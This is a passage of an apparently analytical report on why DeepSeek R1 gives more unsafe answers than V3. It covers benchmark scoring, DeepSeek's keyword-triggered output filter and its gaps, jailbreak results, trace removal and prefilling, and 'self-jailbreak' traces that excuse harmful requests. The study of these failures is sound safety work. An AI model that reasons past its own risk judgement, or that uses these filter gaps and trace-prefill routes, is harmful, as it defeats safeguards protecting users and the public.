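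DeepSeek doesn't report the number of prompts, but all ten HarmBench scores in its comparison are consistent with a set of 300. If so, V3 gave 99 unsafe responses and R1 gave 126 unsafe answers, or 195 with the trace included. The difference in answers is about 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence of a real gap. The increase from including the trace is nearly six standard errors.

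On DeepSeek's five other public benchmarks, hiding the trace changed R1's score by at most 1.1 points. On two of them, R1 scored slightly worse with the trace hidden, which is odd because a judge who reads more text should usually find more harm. This may be because the scores with and without the trace come from separate runs. DeepSeek took four of the benchmark scores from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many companies' models through the same tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) launched the project's safety tests with five benchmarks and 24 models. Stanford NLP (2025) hosts a HELM run from February 2025 that lists R1 with hidden reasoning as a separate model. Differences between runs could easily explain a change of about a point, but not a change of 23 points.

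The name "HarmBench" also covers several different tests. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, HELM gives each request to the model directly and uses its own classifier, whereas the original benchmark applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a judge built on Llama 2 13B. DeepSeek replaced that judge with GPT-4o because it found the smaller model unreliable. It says it otherwise followed the official method, but it doesn't say which attacks it used, if any. R1's 35.0% is therefore not comparable with a HarmBench score from HELM.

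### How much copyright explains

DeepSeek's copyright explanation for R1's low score can account for at most about half of the failures in the row that includes the trace. HarmBench has 100 copyright requests among its text prompts. Even if DeepSeek's 300 prompts included all of them and R1 failed every one, 95 of R1's 195 failures would still be among the other 200 prompts.

Copyright probably explains even less of the gap between R1 and V3, because V3 may fail the same requests. Marjanović and colleagues left copyright out and found 24 more harmful responses from R1 than from V3 on 200 requests. DeepSeek's answer-only scores differ by 27. If the two teams' prompts and judges were equivalent, copyright requests would have added only three failures to the difference. The judges differed, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that copyright requests lowered both models' scores by similar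 amounts. If so, they would matter more when comparing R1 with another company's model.

### Whether a harmful trace before a refusal is unsafe

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to break into the United Nations' networks. R1's trace discusses phishing emails and a route through an outside supplier, followed by a statement that this would be illegal, and the final answer is a one-line refusal. A judge who reads only the answer marks the response as safe, but one who also reads the trace may well mark it as unsafe.

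The case for calling a response unsafe even when it ends in a refusal is that anyone who runs R1's weights can still read the harmful ideas in the trace. Zhou and colleagues treat such responses as the more serious of two kinds in which the trace is less safe than the answer. DeepSeek took a similar view in training, where its safety reward model scored the trace along with the answer.

But a model may need to describe a danger to recognise it, and the description may be of little use to an attacker. In the other kind of case Zhou and colleagues describe, R1 identifies the problem early and works toward a safer way to help. For example, when asked how to get reworded articles past a plagiarism checker, it considers legitimate ways to paraphrase. A strict judge could mark this trace as unsafe because it discusses the topic of the request. A service can also hide traces from its users, so that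 a harmful trace before a refusal reaches nobody outside the company.

Counting harmful reasoning traces and scoring only final answers are both reasonable, but they answer different questions. Someone deciding whether to release a model's weights should count harmful traces, because users will be able to read them. Someone asking whether reasoning makes a model more willing to help with harm should score the answers, since V3 has no trace to compare. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) labels refusal or compliance from the final answer alone. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels the trace and the answer separately, which seems better because readers can use whichever label suits their question.

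Scoring traces also introduces more error. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guardrail models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe text, on 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and answer. Smaller models from Alibaba and Google wrote the traces and answers, not V3 or R1. Fourteen of the 18 classifiers had lower F1 scores on traces than on answers. F1 combines how much unsafe text a classifier catches with how often its flags are correct. The best classifier scored 84.3% on traces and 86.1% on answers, while WildGuard scored 59.6% and 69.9%. GPT-4o, the judge in most studies of V3 and R1, was not tested, so the size of its error on traces is unknown.

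### Separate rates for traces and answers

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to score R1's traces and answers separately on four of their tests, with the same instructions for both. The table shows unsafe rates, converted from their safety rates, and includes V3's for comparison.

| Test | V3 (%) | R1, answer (%) | R1, trace (%) | Trace minus answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 61.2 | 48.4 | 51.5 | +3.1 |
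| Cyberattacks | 85.4 | 92.6 | 95.2 | +2.6 |
| Code interpreter | 17.8 | 50.4 | 61.1 | +10.7 |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 84.6 | 66.8 | 81.1 | +14.3 |

The traces were less safe than the answers every time, but the gap was much smaller than the 23 points in DeepSeek's HarmBench test. Part of the reason may be that Zhou and colleagues judged each trace on its own. If a judge marks a response as unsafe when either the trace or the answer is harmful, the unsafe rate will be at least as high as the higher of the two separate rates.

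The WildGuard answer rate of 66.8% conflicts with the paper's main jailbreak result of 73.9%, a difference of 7.1 points, or about 58 of the 810 prompts. The WildGuard figures also differ for R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's data, at 71.3% and 74.6%. For both models, the answer rates on the other three tests match the main results exactly. The error therefore seems confined to WildGuard, perhaps because the researchers used a different run or subset of prompts for one of the tables. The mismatch remains in the November 2025 version of the paper.

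The mismatch also affects the gap between trace and answer. If 73.9% is the correct unsafe rate for answers and the trace rate is also correct, the gap is 7.2 points, about half of what the table shows. At least 81.1% of R1's responses would then be unsafe in the trace, the answer or both, so counting both parts would cut R1's lead over V3 on WildGuard to 3.5 points or less, and could eliminate it. On AIR-Bench, R1's traces alone were still almost 10 points safer than V3's answers.

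GPT-4o, the judge, agreed with human reviewers on 96.7% of 240 responses to prompts from AIR-Bench and the cyberattack test. Zhou and colleagues report this check for the models' responses but not for their reasoning traces, which Wu and colleagues' results suggest are harder to judge.

DeepSeek doesn't specify whether GPT-4o, the judge in its in-house tests, read R1's reasoning traces or only its answers. It describes the judge as labelling question-and-answer pairs, which suggests the answer alone. But the in-house results use the plain name "DeepSeek-R1", which in DeepSeek's public benchmark results refers to the version scored with the trace. If the traces were included, they could account for all of R1's 7.6-point disadvantage on direct questions. They could hardly account for all of the 49.5-point gap under jailbreaks, but an effect as large as the one on HarmBench would account for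 nearly half of it.

### How DeepSeek's filter works

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how the filter, called the risk control system, reviews a conversation.

1. After each round of conversation, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often appear in risky conversations. If nothing matches, the review ends there.
2. If something matches, the system sends the question and the response to V3, together with a review prompt that sets out 11 safety standards.
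3. V3 analyses the response and lists the numbers of any standards it breaks, or −1 if it breaks none.
4. The system uses this result to decide whether to withdraw the exchange.

Under the first standard, V3 must watch for role-play, leading questions and other tricks, and a disclaimer doesn't excuse unsafe content. The rest cover familiar harms such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, but a response can also break them in ways that most safety tests would ignore, such as predicting a stock market crash, explaining how to get around network restrictions or promising to send an email. One standard requires compliance with local policies and laws, so the filter may withdraw political answers that a safety test would never count as harmful.

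DeepSeek ran its in-house tests with and without this system.

| | V3 (%) | V3 with filter (%) | R1 (%) | R1 with filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, unsafe | 17.6 | 5.3 | 25.2 | 8.5 |
| Direct questions, rejected | 8.1 | 25.4 | 5.6 | 27.3 |
| Jailbreaks, unsafe | 36.4 | 2.3 | 85.9 | 4.3 |
| Jailbreaks, rejected | 8.9 | 46.5 | 1.9 | 87.3 |

Under jailbreaks, the filter cut the gap in unsafe rates from 49.5 points to 2.0, removing about 94% of V3's unsafe responses and 95% of R1's. On direct questions it removed only 70% and 66%, so both filtered models were safer under jailbreaks. The keyword list probably explains this difference. A jailbreak template adds a lot of text, which makes a keyword match more likely, while a short, politely worded question may contain no listed word and never reach V3.

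V3 gave unsafe responses to more than a third of the jailbreaks, but when used as a reviewer, it caught nearly all of those responses. It could evidently recognise much of the harm it had failed to refuse, so a model's failure to refuse is poor evidence that it can't tell a request is harmful. The reviewer has an easier task, since it judges a finished answer against written rules and is explicitly told to look for a trick.

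Testing only the filtered service could seriously mislead someone about which model is more cautious. With the filter, R1 appears to reject 87.3% of jailbreaks and V3 only 46.5%. Without the filter, R1 rejected 1.9%. Nearly all of R1's apparent refusals are responses that the filter withdrew, and there are so many because R1 produced so many unsafe responses.

The filter also blocked some good answers. On direct questions, the share of responses that were safe but not rejections fell by 5.0 percentage points for each model, or about 56 of the 1,120 questions. This could happen because GPT-4o accepted answers with suitable warnings, while V3's instructions did not allow them.

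On HarmBench, the filter closed the gap between the models' answers, raising V3's safety score to 96.0% and R1's answer-only score to 96.3%. With the trace included, R1 scored 89.3%. So in about 7% of cases, the judge found something unsafe in the trace but the filter didn't block the exchange. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the filter checks traces. This result suggests that it either doesn't or applies a looser standard to them than the judge did.

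### Testing the service or the weights

Downloaded weights come without this filter, so testing them measures the model alone, while testing through DeepSeek's service measures the model and the filter together. The in-house jailbreak results show the effect of mixing the two kinds of test in one study.

| V3 tested as | R1 tested as | Gap in unsafe rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Weights | +49.5 |
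| Service with filter | Service with filter | +2.0 |
| Service with filter | Weights | +83.6 |
| Weights | Service with filter | −32.1 |

The +2.0 is the difference that users of the filtered service would face, and the +49.5 is the difference for someone who downloads the models. Only the comparison of weights with weights is much use for studying training or reasoning. The two mixed rows aren't errors, but they don't measure anything useful.

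Even "DeepSeek's service" may be too vague, because DeepSeek says its official services use the filter without distinguishing the chat website from the API that developers and most researchers use. Because the filter reviews a response after the model writes it, a program that saves the text as it is written could record an answer that the service later withdraws.

### Other settings that studies seldom match

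DeepSeek gives the temperature and output limit for its capability tests but not for its safety tests, and it doesn't say whether the safety tests used a system prompt.

Temperature can change a safety result even when it doesn't garble the text. Suppose R1 would refuse a certain request 70% of the time and comply 30%. At a temperature of 0.6, repeated tests would record some unsafe responses. At zero, R1 would give nearly the same response every time, probably a refusal, and the weakness would not show up. If the odds were reversed, testing at zero would make R1 look worse than it is. DeepSeek drew between 4 and 64 responses per question for many of its capability scores, and safety tests would also benefit from repeated sampling.

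When R1 reaches the output limit before it answers, its score depends on how the judge treats an empty answer. Zhou and colleagues consider empty answers safe because they help nobody, but found that GPT-4o sometimes marked them as unsafe. R1's answer-only unsafe rate on HarmBench is 42%. If a tighter limit had left a random tenth of its answers empty, the measured rate would be 37.8% if the judge marked them all as safe and 47.8% if it marked them all as unsafe. R1's 9-point gap with V3 would become 4.8 or 14.8 points.

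System prompts are harder to match because R1's model card advises against them. Putting a safety instruction in V3's system prompt but giving R1 none would favour V3. An evaluator can avoid this by putting the same instruction in the user's message for both models, or by leaving it out for both.

Studies also differ in how they treat refusals. On the public benchmarks, DeepSeek counted its filter's automatic refusals as safe. Its multilingual test instead gave a rejection four-fifths credit. Under that rule, V3 would earn 88.4% of the possible points on the filtered jailbreak results, and R1 would earn 78.2%. The 2-point gap in unsafe rates becomes a 10-point gap in scores, although the responses are the same. Counting every refusal as fully safe has the opposite fault, because a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

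For readers to interpret a safety gap between V3 and R1, a report should state:

- the exact release of each model, where it ran and on what dates
- whether a filter was active, and how the evaluators counted withdrawn responses
- whether the judge read R1's answer, its trace or both, with separate rates if possible
- the judge and its instructions, including how it treated refusals, warnings and empty answers
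- the temperature, system prompt and output limit for each model, and how many responses hit the limit
- the number of prompts of each kind, with copyright requests listed separately

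## Tests that change the reasoning but keep R1's weights

Using the same prompts, judge and filter for V3 and R1 gives a fairer measure of the gap between them, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the reasoning R1 does as it answers. To measure that part, a researcher has to run R1's weights with and without a reasoning trace. The difference between the two runs is the answer-time term of the decomposition.

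Most tests of this kind use R1's distilled models, six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's 805,000 supervised examples. They are much cheaper to run than R1 and produce similar reasoning traces, but they never went through R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, where DeepSeek applied its safety reward model.

### Removing, shortening and extending the trace

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, changed the traces of all six distilled models in three ways. ZeroThink closes the trace before the model writes anything in it. LessThink fills the trace with one fixed sentence about being able to answer without much thought. MoreThink keeps the trace open until the model has tried to close it ten times or written 10,000 tokens. It can also insert a word such as "Wait" to prompt more reasoning.

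They used 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 250 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a collection that language models wrote using tactics from real conversations. The judge was Llama-Guard, which agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses. The table shows their safety rates converted to unsafe rates, in per cent.

| Model | StrongREJECT: normal | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink | WildJailbreak: normal | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
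|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 80.8 | 4.8 | 28.8 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 7.2 | 31.6 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 63.6 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 57.8 | 50.4 | 10.8 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Llama 8B | 53.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 38.7 | 51.2 | 3.2 | 29.2 | 48.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 57.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 26.8 | 45.2 | 2.4 | 18.8 | 42.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 49.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 23.6 | 42.8 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 41.2 |
| Llama 70B | 44.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.1 | 32.8 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 26.4 |
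| Full R1 | 15.3 | not run | not run | not run | 37.2 | not run | not run | not run |

With an empty trace, five of the six models failed on just one of the 310 direct requests. The result doesn't seem to depend on the temperature of zero used in these runs. When Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 60 requests at a temperature of 0.6, the 70B model's unsafe rate still fell from 40% to zero with an empty trace. Since the weights and prompts stayed the same, the change to the trace must have caused the fall.

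Some of the fall comes from the scoring, however. Jiang and colleagues judged the trace and answer together, and an empty trace contains nothing to flag. When they scored the two separately for the distilled models and full R1, 36.5% of the answers to StrongREJECT requests were unsafe. The seven normal scores in the table average about 52%, so scoring the trace may have added roughly 16 points. A fall from 36.5% to the ZeroThink average of about 1% would still be very large.

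Longer traces also made the models safer, at least on direct requests. MoreThink cut the 70B model's unsafe rate from 44.7% to 13.1%, perhaps because extra reasoning gives a model more chances to reverse course. The benefit is much less certain under jailbreaks, where only the 1.5B model improved by more than two standard errors.

*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) also found that an empty trace makes models refuse more. The effect appeared in distilled models and in QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so it isn't limited to models that learned to reason by imitation.

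Although *SafeChain* includes full R1 only with its normal trace, that score still limits how large R1's answer-time term can be. An unsafe rate can't fall below zero, so

U(R1, thinking) − U(R1, not thinking) ≤ U(R1, thinking)

An empty trace can therefore improve R1's safety on the StrongREJECT requests by at most 15.3 points. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, who had GPT-4o count refusals, the limit is only 4.4 points because R1 already refused 95.6% of the requests. Both limits are well below 44 points, so R1 can't match the 70B model's fall on these requests. For jailbreaks the limit is much higher, at 37 points in *SafeChain* and 89 in the test by Zhao and colleagues, where R1 refused only 10.75% of WildJailbreak prompts.

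### An empty trace does not turn R1 into V3

The main weakness of ZeroThink is that DeepSeek rarely trained R1 to answer without a trace, so an empty trace before a harmful request is an unusual input. R1's response may poorly predict how it would behave if DeepSeek had trained it to answer directly. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) classifies the distilled models as having no non-thinking mode and compares them with separate chat models instead.

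Putting a ZeroThink result into the decomposition shows why this matters. Marjanović and colleagues measured unsafe rates of 30% for R1 and 18% for V3 on HarmBench. Suppose that an empty trace lowered R1's rate to 1%, about the average for the distilled models on StrongREJECT. Then

30 − 18 = (30 − 1) + (1 − 18)

12 = 29 − 17

The weights term would be −17 points. Taken literally, this would mean that R1's training made it far safer than V3 and that its traces then more than undid the benefit. That is possible but would be surprising, because R1 probably saw only about a thousand harmlessness prompts in reinforcement learning. More likely, an empty trace itself pushes R1 towards refusing.

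Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a cleaner test because they were trained to answer both with and without thinking, and users can switch between the two modes. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four model sizes in both modes and judged only the final answers.

| Qwen3 size | Unsafe, thinking off (%) | Unsafe, thinking on (%) | Change (points) |
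|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | +5.7 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | +9.1 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | +2.5 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | +1.7 |

Thinking made Qwen3 models of every size less safe, and the difference was statistically significant for the three smaller ones. But the effects are far smaller than in *SafeChain*, where removing the trace lowered unsafe rates by 32 to 76 percentage points. The prompts differ, *SafeChain* also scored the traces, and the larger Qwen3 models had less room to improve. Still, the contrast fits the idea that an empty trace has an exaggerated effect on a model that wasn't trained for it.

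Yang tried four jailbreak methods on the same four sizes of Qwen3, using two sets of harmful requests. In 29 of the 32 comparisons, attacks succeeded more often with thinking on. One method's results are nearly identical on the two sets, which is suspicious, but without the duplicates the count is still 25 of 28. The increases were often modest. For the 8B model, an attack that appends a computer-generated string to the request succeeded 0.8% of the time with thinking off and 9.2% with it on.

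Other results suggest that whether thinking raises or lowers risk depends on the model. In *SafeRBench* (2025), thinking increased risk in the smallest Qwen3 model, reduced it in mid-sized ones and increased it again in the 235B model. R1 is larger than any of these, and because the pattern reverses twice, there is no obvious way to extrapolate it to R1.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* also tests harmless requests. Qwen3-8B and three reasoning models from other developers each answered every prompt 32 times with thinking and 32 times without. The majority outcome, refusal or compliance, was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where thinking changed the outcome, three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. Thinking changed how readily the models answered but didn't make them better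 at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. An unsafe rate alone can't show whether a model has become better at telling them apart or just more or less willing to answer, and the ZeroThink results in *SafeChain* cover only harmful prompts.

DeepSeek's later models, such as V3.1, offer both modes in one set of weights, but those weights are not R1's.

### Changing what the trace contains

Asking R1 to think briefly would be a milder test than removing its trace. This is unlikely to work well, because Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 can't control how long it reasons.

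Comparing the long and short traces that a model writes on its own is easier but can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues compared R1's 70B distilled model with the Llama chat model from which DeepSeek made it. On StrongREJECT, the distilled model's traces were about 55% longer where it did worse than the chat model than where it did better. This is only a correlation, and compliance may cause the longer traces rather than result from them, because a model that is going to comply has an answer to plan. Jiang and colleagues' finding that unsafe responses tend to be longer has the same weakness.

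Researchers can get better evidence by writing part of the trace themselves. In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), adding text to the traces of distilled models from 7B to 70B improved their safety by 10% to 25% on SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests. Yang inserted an opening that checks whether the request is safe, which cut the computer-generated string's success rate on the 8B Llama-based model from 39.0% to 1.0%.

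These experiments show that the text of a trace can change the answer. They also help explain LessThink, which replaces the model's own reasoning with a sentence that contains no plan for the harmful task. Its effect may come as much from the missing plan as from the shorter reasoning. But a trace written by researchers can change a model's answer even if the model's own traces usually have little influence, so the experiments don't establish why R1 fails when no one edits its reasoning.

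### What R1's traces contain when it fails

Zhou and colleagues read R1's traces under jailbreaks and describe three patterns of failure. In the first, the trace mentions a danger but continues with the request. In the second, it mentions a danger but accepts the jailbreak's cover story. In the third, it never mentions safety. They also observe that R1 usually refuses when its trace concludes that a request is unsafe, while chat models tend to refuse immediately. They give examples but no counts.

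In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts through several reasoning models, including full R1 and three sizes of Qwen3. Llama-Guard judged the answers, and a separate Qwen model judged whether the early part of each trace identified a risk. They call it self-jailbreak when a trace identifies a risk but later overrides that judgment and leads to an unsafe answer. By their count, self-jailbreak accounts for 93.7% of R1's failures. In the rest, the trace did not identify the harm.

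They sorted the self-jailbreaks by how the trace justified going ahead.

| Justification in the trace | R1 (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-14B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning will be enough | 57.0 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| The user probably means well | 40.9 | 36.9 | 38.6 | 36.9 |
| Faulty logic | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The similarity between R1 and Qwen3 suggests that these justifications aren't specific to DeepSeek's training. The results also depend on the judge, because the share of warnings is large and an answer with a suitable warning could count as safe in DeepSeek's own tests.

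The 93.7% figure comes from labelling finished traces, so it is correlational and doesn't establish that reasoning leads R1 to comply when it would otherwise have refused. Suppose R1's traces mention a risk in 94% of its responses to jailbreaks, safe and unsafe alike. Then about 94% of its failures would contain such a mention even if the reasoning that followed had no effect on the answer. A better test would stop each trace just after it identifies the risk, have R1 answer from there, and measure how often it refuses.

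*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* describes an experiment along these lines, though not on R1. It cut traces off at various points and generated eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, the disagreement among them is

4q(1 − q)

This measure is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. One differing answer among eight gives 0.44. With the first 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 for all four models, and it fell further as more of the trace was included.

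The outcome was often predictable even earlier, at the first token of the trace. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state at that token predicted refusal or compliance with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that the internal state caused the outcome, but together with the cutting experiment, it suggests that much of the apparent debate in a trace comes after the outcome is nearly settled. R1 may differ from these models, but if it doesn't, some of the self-jailbreaks that Mao and colleagues counted are justifications for an answer that R1 would have given anyway.

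### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked inside the network for the point at which refusal fails. They trained a linear probe, a small classifier that estimates the probability of refusal from the vector of internal values h at a given token:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

Here the probe learns w and b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on 256 examples, then applied it along the whole trace. In several models with poor safety, the score rose during the trace, stayed high, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed text that closes the trace. They call this drop the refusal cliff.

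They interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that something later suppresses. But their refusal examples came from harmful requests and their other examples from ordinary conversations, so the probe may have partly learned to detect harmful subjects. If so, the high scores would mean only that the network represents the request as harmful while it reasons. The probe can't show which interpretation is right because it only reads the network without changing it.

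Yin and colleagues therefore also identified and switched off attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, whose output lowered the refusal score at the cliff. Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10%. Before the intervention, the rates for the 7B and 8B distilled models were 31% and 32% on one set of direct requests. This is causal evidence that the heads contribute to unsafe answers, although switching off heads can have side effects, and Yin and colleagues warn that removing many may make the output collapse. In a separate test on the same two models, they cut the traces short. The cliff became smaller and the models refused more often, consistent with the ZeroThink result.

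They did not test full R1. They also found little or no cliff in Qwen3's thinking models and Microsoft's Phi-4, so the cliff isn't a general feature of reasoning models. The distilled models learned from R1's supervised data, which makes a cliff in R1 plausible, but R1's later safety training could have reduced or removed it.

### Refusals with no reasoning at all

Some of R1's refusals can't come from answer-time reasoning because R1 writes no trace before giving them. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China. They kept only prompts that R1 censored and that three models from other companies did not flag as harmful. R1 left its trace empty on these prompts, then gave a scripted answer favourable to the Chinese government in 97.3% of cases and openly refused in the other 2.7%. On most other prompts it reasoned as usual.

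R1's censorship is very consistent. When Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 topics, R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics. They saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects, so it also depends on the form of the request. Such a fixed response to certain questions suggests that the censorship comes from training rather than from R1's reasoning as it answers.

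V3 gives some of the same responses. It censored 1,344 of the 10,030 prompts (13.4%), almost always with a scripted answer. Most of its 48 open refusals were about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The gap between 13.4% and R1's 100% is misleading because Naseh and colleagues chose prompts that had triggered censorship in R1. In Perplexity's test, which is not known to have selected prompts this way, the two models' rates differed by only about 12 percentage points.

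R1's political refusals seem more likely to come from its last stage of reinforcement learning than from its supervised examples. The distilled models learned from the same examples but censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts. Naseh and colleagues also added ten censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples, and a 7B Qwen model trained on that set censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan. If R1's supervised data had contained many such answers, its distilled models would probably censor far more than they do. However, DeepSeek could have removed these answers before it trained the distilled models. If the refusals do come from reinforcement learning, that would mean DeepSeek's unpublished safety guidelines cover politics.

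Naseh and colleagues then made full R1 start a trace on the same prompts by adding text that imitates the opening of one. R1 gave an uncensored answer to 97.9% of them. In 202 of the 215 failures, R1 wrote out its reasoning and still refused or gave a scripted answer. R1's censorship was too consistent for chance to explain such a large change, so this is good causal evidence from the full model that starting a trace can remove a refusal. Like ZeroThink, however, the test relies on an unusual input, in this case a started trace on questions where R1 had apparently learned to leave the trace empty.

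These refusals also suggest why an empty trace might make R1 more likely to refuse. If R1 learned during training that refusals often follow an empty trace, closing the trace early could trigger a refusal even when the subject isn't political. A researcher could check this by closing R1's trace on harmless requests and counting the refusals. The explanation fits the distilled models less well, because they rarely produce these political refusals but still refused nearly everything under ZeroThink.

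### What this leaves open about V3

The firmest result for full R1 is that starting a trace makes it much more willing to answer political questions. The distilled models suggest that R1's normal traces also raise its unsafe rate on harmful requests, but they don't reliably indicate by how much. A ZeroThink run on the full weights would measure the answer-time term, and a matching run on harmless requests would show how far to trust that measurement.

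Neither run would show why R1 differs from V3 without its reasoning trace. A low unsafe rate with an empty trace could result from good safety training or just from the strange input, and these explanations have opposite implications for the weights term.

It is also unclear whether a trace would make V3 less safe. The two models share a tokenizer, so a researcher could give V3 the traces that R1 wrote before its unsafe answers and let V3 write the final answer. If V3 complied about as often as R1, the text of the traces would be enough to produce unsafe answers. If V3 mostly refused, R1's unsafe answers would depend on how R1 was trained to use that text. Pasted-in traces would be as unfamiliar to V3 as empty ones are to R1, so the test would need a control in which V3 receives R1's traces for harmless requests.

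## Experiments that change the training

Removing a model's reasoning trace shows how reasoning affects its answer, but not how training made it more likely to refuse or comply. Testing that requires changing the training and keeping everything else fixed. No one appears to have published such an experiment starting from V3-Base. The closest evidence comes from smaller models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and from two retrained versions of the full-size R1.

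### Reasoning training on harmless problems

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared nine reasoning models with the models they were trained from. Each model answered the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. GPT-5 rated each final answer from 1 to 5, and any answer rated above 1 counted as unsafe. Unsafe rates rose from below 5% in the starting models to between 60% and 95% in the reasoning models, although the added training was mostly in subjects such as mathematics and code.

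The threshold is strict, since a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail scores 2. Yong and Bach also fixed each trace at 500 tokens. This may have raised the rates a little, because distilled models tend to handle direct requests more safely when they reason for longer. Neither choice could plausibly explain a rise of 55 points or more.

The clearest case is s1.1-7B. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba chat model that already refused harmful requests, on 1,000 worked solutions to science and maths problems. The resulting model gave unsafe answers to 80.2% of the harmful requests. DeepSeek's two distilled models are harder to interpret because the paper lists their starting points only as Qwen and Llama 3.1, so it is less clear how much safety training they had before distillation.

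Most of the nine models learned to reason at least partly by imitation. Yong and Bach list two as trained only by reinforcement learning, but one of these, from Nvidia, started from a distilled R1 model, which had already learned from R1's traces. Only one model, with 14B parameters, therefore provides evidence that reinforcement learning by itself can weaken refusals. This limited evidence matters for R1 because its last training stage included 1,300 steps of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems alone.

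To separate the effect of training from that of answer-time reasoning, Yong and Bach found a direction in the network's internal values that distinguishes complying from refusing. They then measured each model's position along it at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning trace. Qwen was strongly on the refusing side and s1.1-7B strongly on the complying side, so the training itself seems to have shifted the model towards compliance. This measures internal values rather than actual refusals, but it is fairly direct evidence that reasoning training can affect the weights term.

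The trace then seems to add to the effect. In 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model, the trace contained a sentence excusing the request, such as by supposing that the user was a security tester. Yong and Bach had s1.1-7B generate replacements for 102 such sentences, repeating until GPT-5 no longer judged the replacement to be an excuse. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered a similar measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The replacements changed either measure by at most 0.2. Artificially raising perceived harm after an excuse also brought back refusals.

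Yong and Bach suggest that models refuse so often with an empty reasoning trace because they have nowhere to write an excuse. This can explain only part of the effect. Emptying the trace removed nearly all of the distilled models' failures, but if excuses precede at most 60% of unsafe answers, at least 40% of the failures need another explanation.

### Repair with fifty safety examples

Yong and Bach then retrained the Qwen chat model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same 1,000 problems plus 50 examples of reasoning about harmful requests. They took the 50 examples from *STAR-1* (2025), a set of 1,000 examples whose traces check each request against published usage policies. The table gives unsafe rates in per cent.

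| Test | Qwen, reasoning only | Qwen, plus 50 safety examples | Llama, reasoning only | Llama, plus 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| With an adaptive attack | 85.4 | 14.3 | 87.2 | 16.7 |
| Reworded in the past tense | 88.6 | 16.8 | 89.4 | 17.2 |
| With the start of the response supplied | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

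The repair did not reduce the Qwen model's accuracy on maths or graduate-level science. It also worked reasonably well against attacks absent from the safety examples, though WildJailbreak still succeeded about a fifth to a quarter of the time. Using all 1,000 safety examples barely helped further. On the Llama model, the rates were 7.8% on StrongREJECT and 21.4% on WildJailbreak. Yong and Bach conclude that the safety data would need to include jailbreaks, because additional plainly worded harmful requests help little.

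R1 may have needed more than a handful of safety examples. Qwen and Llama had learned to refuse before their reasoning training, so 50 examples may have been enough to extend that behavior to a new format. V3-Base had no such training, so R1 had to learn most of its refusals from scratch. It is also unclear whether the number of safety examples matters or their share of the data. Fifty in 1,050 is 4.8%, and the same share of R1's second supervised set would be about 38,000 examples.

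About 37% of the repaired model's safe responses still had a trace containing at least one excuse, but the model refused anyway. This is another reason not to treat an excuse in one of R1's traces as the cause of the unsafe answer that follows, however often the two occur together.

### Whether any fine-tuning would do the same

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning itself weakens safety, whether or not it teaches reasoning. A model that has learned to refuse may do so less often after fine-tuning on anything else, even harmless text. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier experiments on this effect to explain why a distilled R1 model was less safe than its starting model. *DeepSeek-R1* also warns that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's safety protections.

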